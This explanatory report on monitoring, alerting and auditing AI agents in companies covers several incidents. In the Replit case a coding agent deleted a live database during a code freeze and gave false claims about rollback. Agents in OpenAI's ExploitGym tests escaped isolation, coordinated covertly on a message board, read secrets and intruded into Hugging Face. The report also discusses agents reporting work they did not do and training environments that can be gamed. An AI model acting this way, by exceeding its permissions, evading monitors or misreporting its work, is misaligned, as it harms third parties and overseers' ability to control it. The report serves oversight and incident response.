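| Visible in | Failure | Signal | Earliest point of detection | Who sees it |
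|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event | Confidential data sent to an unapproved tool | Upload to an AI site outside the approved list | The upload, or just before it if software blocks it | Information security |
| One event | Action outside permissions | A refused tool call, or an accepted one above the agent's limit | The attempt | IT, information security |
| One event | Mass deletion | A delete command on live data | Before the command runs, if it needs approval | IT, the data's owner |
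| One event | Runaway spending | A session's cost passes a limit | During the session | IT, finance |
| One session | Agent reports work it did not do | No matching change in the other system | End of the session | Business owner, through a script |
| One session | Agent drifts from its task | Tool calls that don't fit the request | A few steps after the drift starts | Information security, through a model-based monitor |
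| Many sessions | Quality falls after a model or settings change | More errors or complaints since a certain date | Days or weeks later | Business owner, IT |
| Many sessions | Agents affect one another | Several agents change the same record or repeat an order | The second agent's action, if IT links the sessions | IT |
| Barely any record | Plausible wrong answer | A mismatch with the truth | When somebody checks it | Anyone who knows the subject |
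| Barely any record | Task left undone | A request with no outcome | When the deadline passes | The person who asked |
| Barely any record | Staff stop checking | Approvals within seconds | Weeks later | Internal audit |

The split order of 2 April is a failure that is visible only across many sessions, because each approval was within the agent's limit. The detection points are best cases, since they assume that the company records the activity and that somebody reads the alerts.

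### Failures that show in one event

Fixed rules can catch most of these failures, because one log entry contains all the information needed to apply the rule. Catching them in time is harder, because a deletion can do all its damage in seconds and an alert afterwards mostly helps with the clean-up.

In the best-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public reply with "We saw Jason's post" (quoted by NDTV), so Replit seems to have learned of the failure from a customer's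 complaint on social media.

A rule that held every delete command on live data until a person approved it would probably have prevented the loss. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent working on the code can't reach live data. It also improved its rollback system, which restores earlier copies of the data, and began building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

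The agent's account of the incident was unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. There is no more reason to trust its claim that it had panicked. An organisation in the same position should start from the database's log and backups, and treat the agent's explanation as a lead to check.

Runaway spending is easy to spot but can grow quickly, because the agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so each step costs more than the last. If each step adds 10 KB, a 50-step session sends about 3.2 million tokens, and an agent stuck in a loop for 300 steps sends about 113 million. At $1 per million tokens, the 50-step session costs about $3 and the loop costs $113. A limit of $20 per session would stop the loop at about step 126. Suppliers' discounts for repeated text would lower these costs.

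Uploads of confidential data from an office computer show up in the proxy log, but those from a private phone usually don't. An agent's attempt to exceed its permissions leaves a trace in its own log and in the system that blocked it. If its permissions are too wide, the same action succeeds and looks normal.

It would therefore help to find excess permissions before an agent runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,187 agent configurations, scoring each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Flagging every permission as excessive scored 0.60, fixed rules scored 0.65, and an AI model scored about 0.70. Neither the rules nor the model beat flagging everything by enough to replace asking the agent's owner which permissions the agent needs.

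### Failures that show only across a session

An agent that reports work it did not do can leave a transcript in which every step looks fine. In Advani's customer-service tests, AI judges did badly at catching this from the transcript alone, so a script has to compare the agent's claim with the system the agent was supposed to change.

Drift from the assigned task is easier to catch, provided the monitor has the original request. Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent to compare chair prices, and by step 30 the agent is rewriting the supplier list. The agent may have permission to make each call, so a monitor can find the problem only by comparing the calls with the request.

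Catching a failing session before it ends is harder. Zhao and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could predict which runs would fail from the first quarter, half or three quarters of a run. The methods used the run's length and structure, not its text. Each method was scored by how often it rated a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 660 customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, even with the whole run.

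On 376 coding runs, a method that used only the run's length scored 0.79 a quarter of the way through the runs, because failed runs tended to be shorter. But this wouldn't work as a live alarm, since nobody knows when a run is a quarter done until it has ended.

### Finding the faulty step

Once somebody knows that a session failed, they have to find where it went wrong. The failure often surfaces long after the mistake. An agent may pick the wrong customer record at step 4, and nobody notices until an email goes to a stranger at step 30. Experts needed 30 to 40 minutes to read each session log for *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Patronus AI.

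Experts marked the type and location of 841 errors in 148 recorded sessions of web research and bug fixing. Eight AI models then read the same records and listed the errors they found. The strictest score is joint accuracy, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines as the share of a model's reported errors that match an expert's in both location and type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18 percent on research and 5 percent on bug fixing. Three of the eight models could not process the longer records. *AgentCompass* (2025) describes a specialised checker that correctly located 66 percent of errors on research and 25 percent on bug fixing, compared with 55 and 24 percent for Gemini, though the checker's developers ran that comparison.

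Those models are now old, and most later tests cover only the narrower question of where a failed session went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts label 220 failed sessions from three agent systems. The label marks the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, so if a later step was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, the label goes on that later step. Experts working separately did not always choose the same step, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

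Zhao and colleagues gave 126 failed sessions to eleven models, and a random guess was right about 12 percent of the time. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, instead trained a small program on labelled failures and tested it on sessions with a planted error and on sessions that had failed on their own. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, planted errors that take effect only several steps later, then varied how much of the record the models could read.

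| Test | Sessions | Checker | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues, May 2025 | 148, natural errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% on research, 24% on bug fixing |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220, natural failures | An agent that searches the record | 30% with full records, 17% without inputs and set-up details |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | 126, natural failures | GPT-5.5 | 45% |
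| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | The same 126 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% |
| Zhu and Pu, August 2026 | 216, planted errors | Five large models | 34–97% with full records, at most 0.5% with thin ones |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | 6,257, planted errors | A trained program | 91% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | 218, natural failures | The same method, retrained | 27% |

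The rows can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and scoring differ. The 2026 models do far better than guessing, but on natural failures they still miss the decisive step about half the time. A reviewer can start reading at the step a model suggests, but should trace that step before including it in a finding.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. Some of the gap between 91 and 27 percent probably comes from training, since Duan and colleagues had thousands of planted failures to train on and only about 200 natural ones. But a vendor's score on planted errors is still weak evidence of how well its monitor will catch a customer's own failures.

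The records matter as much as the model. When the records had little detail, the five models in Zhu and Pu's test could still tell almost perfectly that a run had failed, because the final status showed it, but they almost never found where the failure began. One of these less detailed versions contained only fields that fit the general OpenTelemetry conventions. When Zhu and Pu removed the content of the agents' decisions, every model's score for finding the origin fell to zero. The test's design explains only part of this drop. Without that content, two runs with different origins look identical, so a model could expect to be right on at most half of the runs, but it could still have gotten some right.

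*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result on 143 of the *TRAIL* sessions. GPT-4o, an older model, was given only each step's name, status and attributes, and it never named the exact step. Always picking the middle step was right only 10 percent of the time on research tasks and 3 percent on bug fixing. These results are a good reason to log what agents decide and send, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

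A company usually doesn't know the correct answer to the task. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the checker's score dropped from 30 to 26 percent when it wasn't given that answer. Models may also name a cause when the evidence can't support one. Zhu and Pu gave five models records that fitted two origins equally well and told them to check whether the evidence was sufficient. Two of them still named a single origin every time.

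### Failures that show only across many sessions

Even a good model gives some poor answers, so a drop in quality may be impossible to see in any one session. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such drops in its Claude products. In both cases, users noticed problems that the company's tests had missed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs from August and September 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent. Two other bugs had appeared in the meantime, one of which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

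Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal level. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Its tests had missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

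An overall error rate can easily hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a request sent to the wrong kind of server is 10 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer. If this happens to 0.8 percent of requests, the overall error rate rises by only 0.08 points, and detecting that rise would require checking hundreds of thousands of answers. Comparing error rates on the right and wrong servers would show the full 10-point gap. An ordinary company can make similar comparisons by counting errors separately for each agent, model version and group of settings.

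The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026. It traces complaints about the coding agent Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the agent faster | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
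| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic chose the reasoning default knowing that its tests had shown slightly lower quality, and it judged the extra speed worth it until users objected. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction had passed weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

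Fortune reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic's explanation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

A company that rents an AI tool can't prevent such changes, but it can notice them sooner. It could run the same 100 tasks with known answers through the tool every day, using the same version and settings as its staff, and keep a running total of the errors. It should also keep a dated list of its own changes and any the supplier announces, because the dates help separate overlapping problems that would otherwise look like a single decline.

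Agents can also cause failures together that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a stock agent orders paper whenever supplies run low, and the purchasing agent holds small orders until Friday to get a discount. On Tuesday the stock agent finds that no paper has arrived, so it orders again. Both agents follow their instructions, but the company gets twice as much paper as it needs. A rule that flags repeated orders of the same item would catch this, but only if it covers both agents. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a study of more than 1,600 recorded sessions with several agents found that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

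### How little of the activity people review

Human reviewers read only a tiny fraction of agent sessions, even at the companies that build the models. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions. Even if staff had read all of those and five times as many minor alerts, they would have reviewed less than 0.1 percent of the sessions. The employees who started the sessions may have watched some of them.

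METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected that to become easier within months. The summary of its findings does not give the share of agent activity that people reviewed.

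METR acknowledges that any company in this exercise could withdraw without the public knowing and could have its private information removed from the report. It also says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims it considered neither solid nor important, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these decisions. The report may therefore be more favorable to the companies than an independent inspection with legal powers would be.

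### Failures that barely show in the records

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research that doesn't exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. He first noticed a book that the report attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and its title seemed outside her field.

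Deloitte did not answer when asked whether AI had produced the errors, but the corrected version, published in early October, disclosed that a generative AI system had been used. In an apology letter to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. It refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

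Complete logs would not have revealed these errors, because they would have shown only a request for text and a response with tidy references. A junior employee could have found the invented references by looking each one up. Catching a misreading of a real judgment would be harder, because somebody would have to read the judgment.

A task that an agent leaves undone may produce no record, so a monitor that reads sessions has nothing to flag. The company can find these tasks by checking whether each request got a response. If 1,000 purchase requests came in last month and 990 have an approval, a refusal or a question back to the sender, somebody should look at the other 10. This check misses requests that the agent closed without doing the work, but a script can find those by checking the purchasing system.

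Staff who approve an agent's requests without checking them are hard to detect because their approvals look the same in the log as careful ones. An approval two seconds after a 10-page request arrives is suspicious, but a high approval rate isn't, since the agent may make few bad requests. A better test is to plant requests that a careful person would refuse. If a manager refuses 12 of 20, they catch around 60 percent of bad requests, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The company should tell staff that it runs such tests and make sure that no planted request can lead to a real payment.

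### Sampled checks and complaints

To find plausible wrong answers, someone who knows the subject has to check outputs against their sources, such as the contract behind a summary or the price list behind a quote. It helps if the checker works out the answer before reading the agent's version, because a fluent answer is easy to agree with. The company picks the outputs at random, because if staff chose them, they would pick the ones that already look odd and miss plausible errors.

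Outsiders revealed all the cases in this section: a customer in the Replit case, users in the Anthropic case and an academic in the Deloitte case. That doesn't prove that complaints work better than internal checks, because organisations rarely publish the failures they catch themselves. But complaints can provide a strong signal with very little work.

Suppose that 2 percent of the invented company's 100,000 monthly outputs are wrong, and that one wrong output in a hundred leads to a complaint. The company would then get 20 complaints a month. If the error rate rose to 3 percent, complaints would rise to 30, but chance alone moves the count by four or five. Checking 2,000 outputs a month would show a rise from 40 errors to 60, where chance moves the count by about six. The sample gives a clearer signal, but checking it at two minutes per output takes 67 hours a month.

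Complaints come only from people who notice an error and mind it. A customer who gets too large a refund will probably keep quiet, and so will the supplier who splits its orders. A job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly scores as weak may never learn of the score. The company should therefore spend most of its checking hours on outputs whose recipients gain from errors or can't see them, and rely more on complaints for the rest.

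Complaints are most useful when the company can trace them to a session. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the tool, or posted examples its engineers could reproduce, enabled it to find the 2026 faults. A company can add a button to its AI tools that sends the session number with the complaint. Outsiders also need a way to report errors to the company, since Lemkin went to social media and Rudge to the press. An address for corrections on every AI-assisted report or email would give the company a chance to hear about errors before the public does.

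## From an alert to a decision to stop

In the invented company, the purchasing agent kept its right to approve for two days after the alert about the split orders. Some agents can do a lot of damage in that time, so a company has to decide in advance how long each kind of alert may wait and who can act on it.

### Severity and time limits

The invented company might sort its alerts like this:

| Severity | Example | Who gets the alert | Time limit | If nobody is sure by then |
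|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent gets round a restriction or uses someone else's account | On-call security staff, by phone, at any hour | 30 minutes | Pause the agent |
| High | An agent approves split orders | The agent's owner and information security | 4 working hours | Withdraw the power involved |
| Moderate | An agent drifts from its task but changes nothing | The agent's owner | 2 working days | Pass it to information security |
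| Low | An agent repeats a refused request once, then stops | Nobody; IT counts these weekly | None | Leave it running |

Severity should depend on what the agent can still do as well as what it has already done. An agent that sent one rude email is less urgent than an agent that opened a harmless file with a stolen password, because the password may open other files too. Faster agents and agents with wider powers need shorter time limits.

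The time limit applies only to the decision whether to pause the agent. Finding the cause can take days, but the decision to pause mostly depends on what the agent did, whether anyone authorised it, and whether the agent can do it again. The reviewer needs the tool calls and their results, the agent's inventory entry, and earlier alerts about the same agent or system. These should include alerts that colleagues have closed, because two odd events are harder to explain away than one.

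Some alerts won't fit any row. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends defining in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident. It suggests thresholds for behaviour such as network scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls, with fixed steps for isolating the agent.

### Who may pause an agent

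The person on call should be able to pause an agent without asking its owner, who may be asleep and has a reason to keep it running. The company should put this authority in writing and give on-call staff a working switch. A 30-minute limit won't help with the purchasing agent as long as IT needs a day to remove its approval right.

A pause can also do harm, because an agent stopped halfway through a task may have approved an order without telling the supplier. It is usually best to remove only the dangerous permission, so that the purchasing agent can no longer approve requests but can still compare them and make recommendations. If an agent has bypassed one restriction, though, it may have bypassed others, so the on-call person should stop all its sessions, disable its account and keep its logs and files for the investigation.

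Restarting an agent should require approval from more people than pausing it, because a mistaken restart can bring the failure back, while a mistaken pause loses some hours of work. Before a restart, the agent's owner and someone from information security could agree in writing on what went wrong and what has changed since.

### When the reviewer is unsure

Reviewers will often still have doubts when the time runs out, so the default action decides many cases. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *C* the cost of a pause, and *M* the further loss if a real failure continues. Pausing costs *C* whether or not the alert is real, and leaving the agent running costs *pM* on average. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

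*p* > *C* / *M*

Suppose a pause costs the company €400, because staff have to handle requests by hand, and letting a real failure continue costs another €12,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 3.3 percent chance of being real. Only 1.8 percent of the company's 509 monthly alerts were real, so pausing an agent for every one would cost about €204,000 a month to prevent €108,000 in losses. Pausing only for the 18 or so alerts that remain after the second check would cost €7,200 and prevent €96,000 in losses.

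If the agent could delete the customer database, *M* might be €2 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.02 percent. The company should then pause the agent on every alert, without waiting for the second check. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, a pause could do more harm than most failures, so the operator needs a manual fallback before making pausing the default.

People have to guess how much harm a needless pause or a missed failure would do, and they tend to err toward not pausing. A needless pause causes obvious problems the same day, and colleagues complain about it. The harm from a missed failure may not show for weeks, and the reviewer may never hear of it. With a written default, the person on call doesn't have to argue for a pause in the middle of the night.

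### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got out and looked for ways to pass the test.

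OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives dates and times in UTC for the events and many of the decisions. The report is OpenAI's own account, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover the company's response. But many of the details are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe.

The table counts the days from each early signal to 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began, and to 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the test runs.

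| Signal | What OpenAI did | Days to the intrusion | Days to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: a team sees agents reach the internet without permission | The incident leaders did not learn its significance | 46 | 54 |
| 27 June: a security tool flags scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July: an alert follows an outage, and staff find that agents have taken over a server | Staff rebuild the server, and evaluations resume on 7 July | 6 | 14 |

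These figures measure how much time OpenAI had to act. A pause on any of those dates may not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents might have tried again after a restart.

In late May, the team also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately left notes for one another. This information was not passed on effectively, and forty days later the leaders handling the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

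On 27 June, the right people got an alert. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the message board and a shared server to move through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the agents had permission to attack only their assigned targets, not OpenAI's network, so the activity was outside the test's limits. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. The agents had also gained administrator access to the shared server on the evening of 26 June, but nobody discovered this until 5 July.

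The response to the outage was much stronger. Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, the software's developer. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had fixed the software, but the agents still tended to look for a way out, and nobody had required that to change before evaluations restarted.

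No one extended the monitoring of agents' behaviour to these tests either. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors covered most internal coding and many training runs, but not these evaluations. The high coverage it reported in March was for coding traffic only. In the IANS article, the security specialist Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring after the June and July discoveries "nothing short of negligence". He was judging from the published timeline, but it does support the factual part of his criticism, because OpenAI knew which server the agents had attacked and restarted the tests without a reliable way to notice the next attempt.

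OpenAI did not respond to the intrusion itself, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

### From the alert of 19 July to the stop

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion came at 12:03 on 19 July. It was about a separate attack that agents had made on OpenAI's own systems, and that attack played no part in the intrusion.

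Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. At 14:43, while the alert was open, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If staff had followed a rule to pause runs after 30 minutes of doubt, they would have done so by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

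On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might soon have made the connection to OpenAI on its own. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. An inventory also helps a company find all the agents it needs to stop.

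Weekend staffing may have been another difficulty, though OpenAI doesn't discuss it. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The alert on 19 July came just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The timing doesn't prove that thin staffing slowed the response, but agents work through weekends, so an on-call plan has to cover them.

### What OpenAI changed

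OpenAI first widened its monitoring and now requires it for agents' reasoning and actions in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use by its more capable Astra model.

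The second change is the pause rule. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff seem to have needed a reason to stop.

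The rule depends on what counts as a false alert. The June alert was true because the scanning did happen, but a reviewer could have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test. A company that copies the rule should therefore define a false alert as one where the agent did not do what the alert describes, or had permission to do it. An alert should not count as false just because the reviewer expected that kind of behavior.

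OpenAI is writing an escalation procedure for misbehaving agents. Its triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by late May. The procedure will name the teams that must take part and the people who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each run individually.

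Some of this still depends on people being available. In *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026), the security news site CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically, but OpenAI's own wording is that staff decide. In late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was still working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. Alerts outside frontier training go out only in working hours, so an alert about an evaluation that went wrong on a Saturday might not go out until Monday.

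Since July, OpenAI has halted this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also delayed the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Stopping one set of evaluations on 27 June would have been far less disruptive. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell how disruptive pausing for every such alert would be.

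OpenAI handled another pause better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its tests had not covered. OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. This restart followed changes to the model and its monitoring, whereas the 7 July restart followed repairs to a server.

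A limit on time or computing power per task can stop an agent without an alert. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. A limit would have ended many of those sessions without anyone judging them, although it would also have cut off some that were making honest progress.

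### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later tested this by replaying the recorded activity. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

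The timing is plausible. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data came at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come at 22:38 on 9 July. This fits the technical report, which places an escape on the night of 9 July. It was Thursday afternoon in California, so the alert would have reached people at work. But agents in these tests had already reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the leak. Either the replay did not flag that earlier access as critical, or OpenAI counted the 30 hours from a later event.

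The bigger problem is that the replay may benefit from hindsight. After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall for this type of behaviour. If the present system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on a case that helped shape it, and it will probably do worse on a failure nobody has studied. Replaying one incident also gives no false positive rate, which matters for hacking tests because harmless sessions are full of suspicious activity. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result.

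Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this type of training on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. This was a real failure, but it resembled the July escape, and a case that OpenAI caught can't show how many others the monitors missed.

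Even after a perfect alert, staff would have needed time to decide whether to stop the agents. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first leak, so a 30-minute review that began with the leak would have ended too late. The extra 30 hours would have been valuable because staff could have stopped the agents before they had anything to share. But after the alert of 27 June, staff let the run continue for 14 days, so the pause rule probably matters more than the faster alert.

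## Scheduled audits and how to set their scope, interval and sample size

A scheduled audit should find rules that staff can't carry out before an incident occurs. For example, a company may require staff to pause a misbehaving agent within 30 minutes, but the person on call may not have the password for the switch.

### An audit of the purchasing agent

The invented company's auditors can't test all 40 agents in depth every year, so they start with those that could do the most harm. An agent that can move money or change records comes before one that only searches manuals. Recent changes, limited monitoring and a long time since the last test also move an agent up the list. The ranking can be wrong, though. If nobody updated the purchasing agent's inventory entry in March, the agent is still listed as only making recommendations and may rank too low. The auditors should therefore also test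 a few low-ranked agents picked at random.

Auditors then check the design of each control by asking whether it would prevent or reveal a failure if everybody followed it. The €5,000 limit fails this check because it doesn't stop split orders. The weekly check of approvals by supplier is better designed, but it relies on the supplier number, so a firm that has registered twice could still split its orders undetected. Comparing bank account numbers would close that gap. Auditors can report a design flaw straight away, without testing whether staff followed the control.

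The controls that pass then need a test of whether they worked all year. Suppose nothing has caught the split orders by January.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agent's permissions match the approval? | Compare the live limit in purchasing's software with the risk team's approval, then send a test request above that approval | The agent approves exceptions, but the approval covers recommendations only |
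| Did someone review each change? | Take every change from the software's own history and look for an earlier approval | The March change has none |
| Are the logs complete? | Match the purchasing system's orders to the agent's tool calls | Some orders have no matching call |
| Did staff act on alerts? | Compare the times of each serious alert, the decision and the pause, and reread some closed alerts | Staff closed an alert after three days without giving a reason |
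| Does the off switch work? | Switch the agent off during a session, then send it another request | The session carries on, or a second key still works |

The test of changes has to start from the software's history, because an auditor who starts from the file of approvals will find a matching change for each one and miss any change that nobody submitted. The off-switch test needs a quiet hour and staff ready to handle requests by hand. In this company the switch would fail the test even though it works, because IT takes a day to remove the approval right and the limit for a serious alert is four working hours.

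For each finding, the auditors' report should give the rule, what they found, the cause, the possible harm, and who will fix it by when. The cause matters most for the March change. Reporting that purchasing can raise limits without telling anyone leads to a fix that covers other agents too, whereas reporting that the agent had the wrong limit leads someone to correct one number. At the deadline, the auditors should rerun the failed test using only records from after the fix, and shouldn't accept an email saying that the work is done.

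### How many sessions to read

Some tests need a person to read sessions, for instance to judge whether the agent's reasons for its exceptions were sound. Suppose that a certain share of all sessions, the violation rate, break a rule. A session picked at random is clean with probability 1 − rate, and *n* such sessions are all clean with probability (1 − rate)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, that probability has to be 5 percent or less. Solving for *n* gives

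*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − rate)

At a rate of 1 percent, *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the auditors need 299 sessions. The last column assumes five minutes per session.

| Violation rate | Violations in 100,000 sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance | Sessions for a 99% chance | Hours of reading (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 459 | 25 |
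| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2,500 |

To detect violations that are ten times rarer, auditors have to read about ten times as many records. They therefore have to decide first what rate would be unacceptable, which depends on how much harm a violation does. A rate of 1 percent may be tolerable for clumsy wording in internal notes, but it would be far too high for payments to the wrong account.

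An audit sample with no violations only puts an upper limit on the likely violation rate. If the auditors read 299 sessions and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, which could still mean hundreds of violations a month. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a sample of 299 has only a 26 percent chance of including a violation.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every violation. A reader who spots two in three needs to read 448 sessions instead of 299 to reach the same confidence. The formula also assumes a random sample of all sessions. Auditors often prefer to pick suspicious ones, such as approvals just under the limit, because this usually finds more violations per hour. But the share of violations among hand-picked sessions can't be applied to the rest, so auditors should report the results from random and hand-picked sessions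 separately.

### When to test every record

Sampling saves people's time, so there is little reason to sample when a program can do the test. A script can match 412 approvals to the log as easily as 40. Some populations are also small enough to check in full by hand. If the agent's settings changed nine times in a year, the auditors should look at all nine.

Violations that span several sessions, such as the split orders, are another reason to test everything. An auditor whose sample included all three requests might still pass them, but a script that totals a year of approvals by supplier would find the pattern.

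Sample size also depends on whether auditors want to detect a problem or find every instance of it. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the exercises in which a model practises tasks for a score, for about a month and reviewed them all. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* reports that more than 10 percent of those in use had faults, such as broken tasks or ways to earn the score without doing the work. A random sample of 29 would very probably have included a faulty one, but Anthropic needed the full review to identify all the environments that needed repair.

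Very rare and serious failures usually call for a full test too. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had got into a real outside system (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

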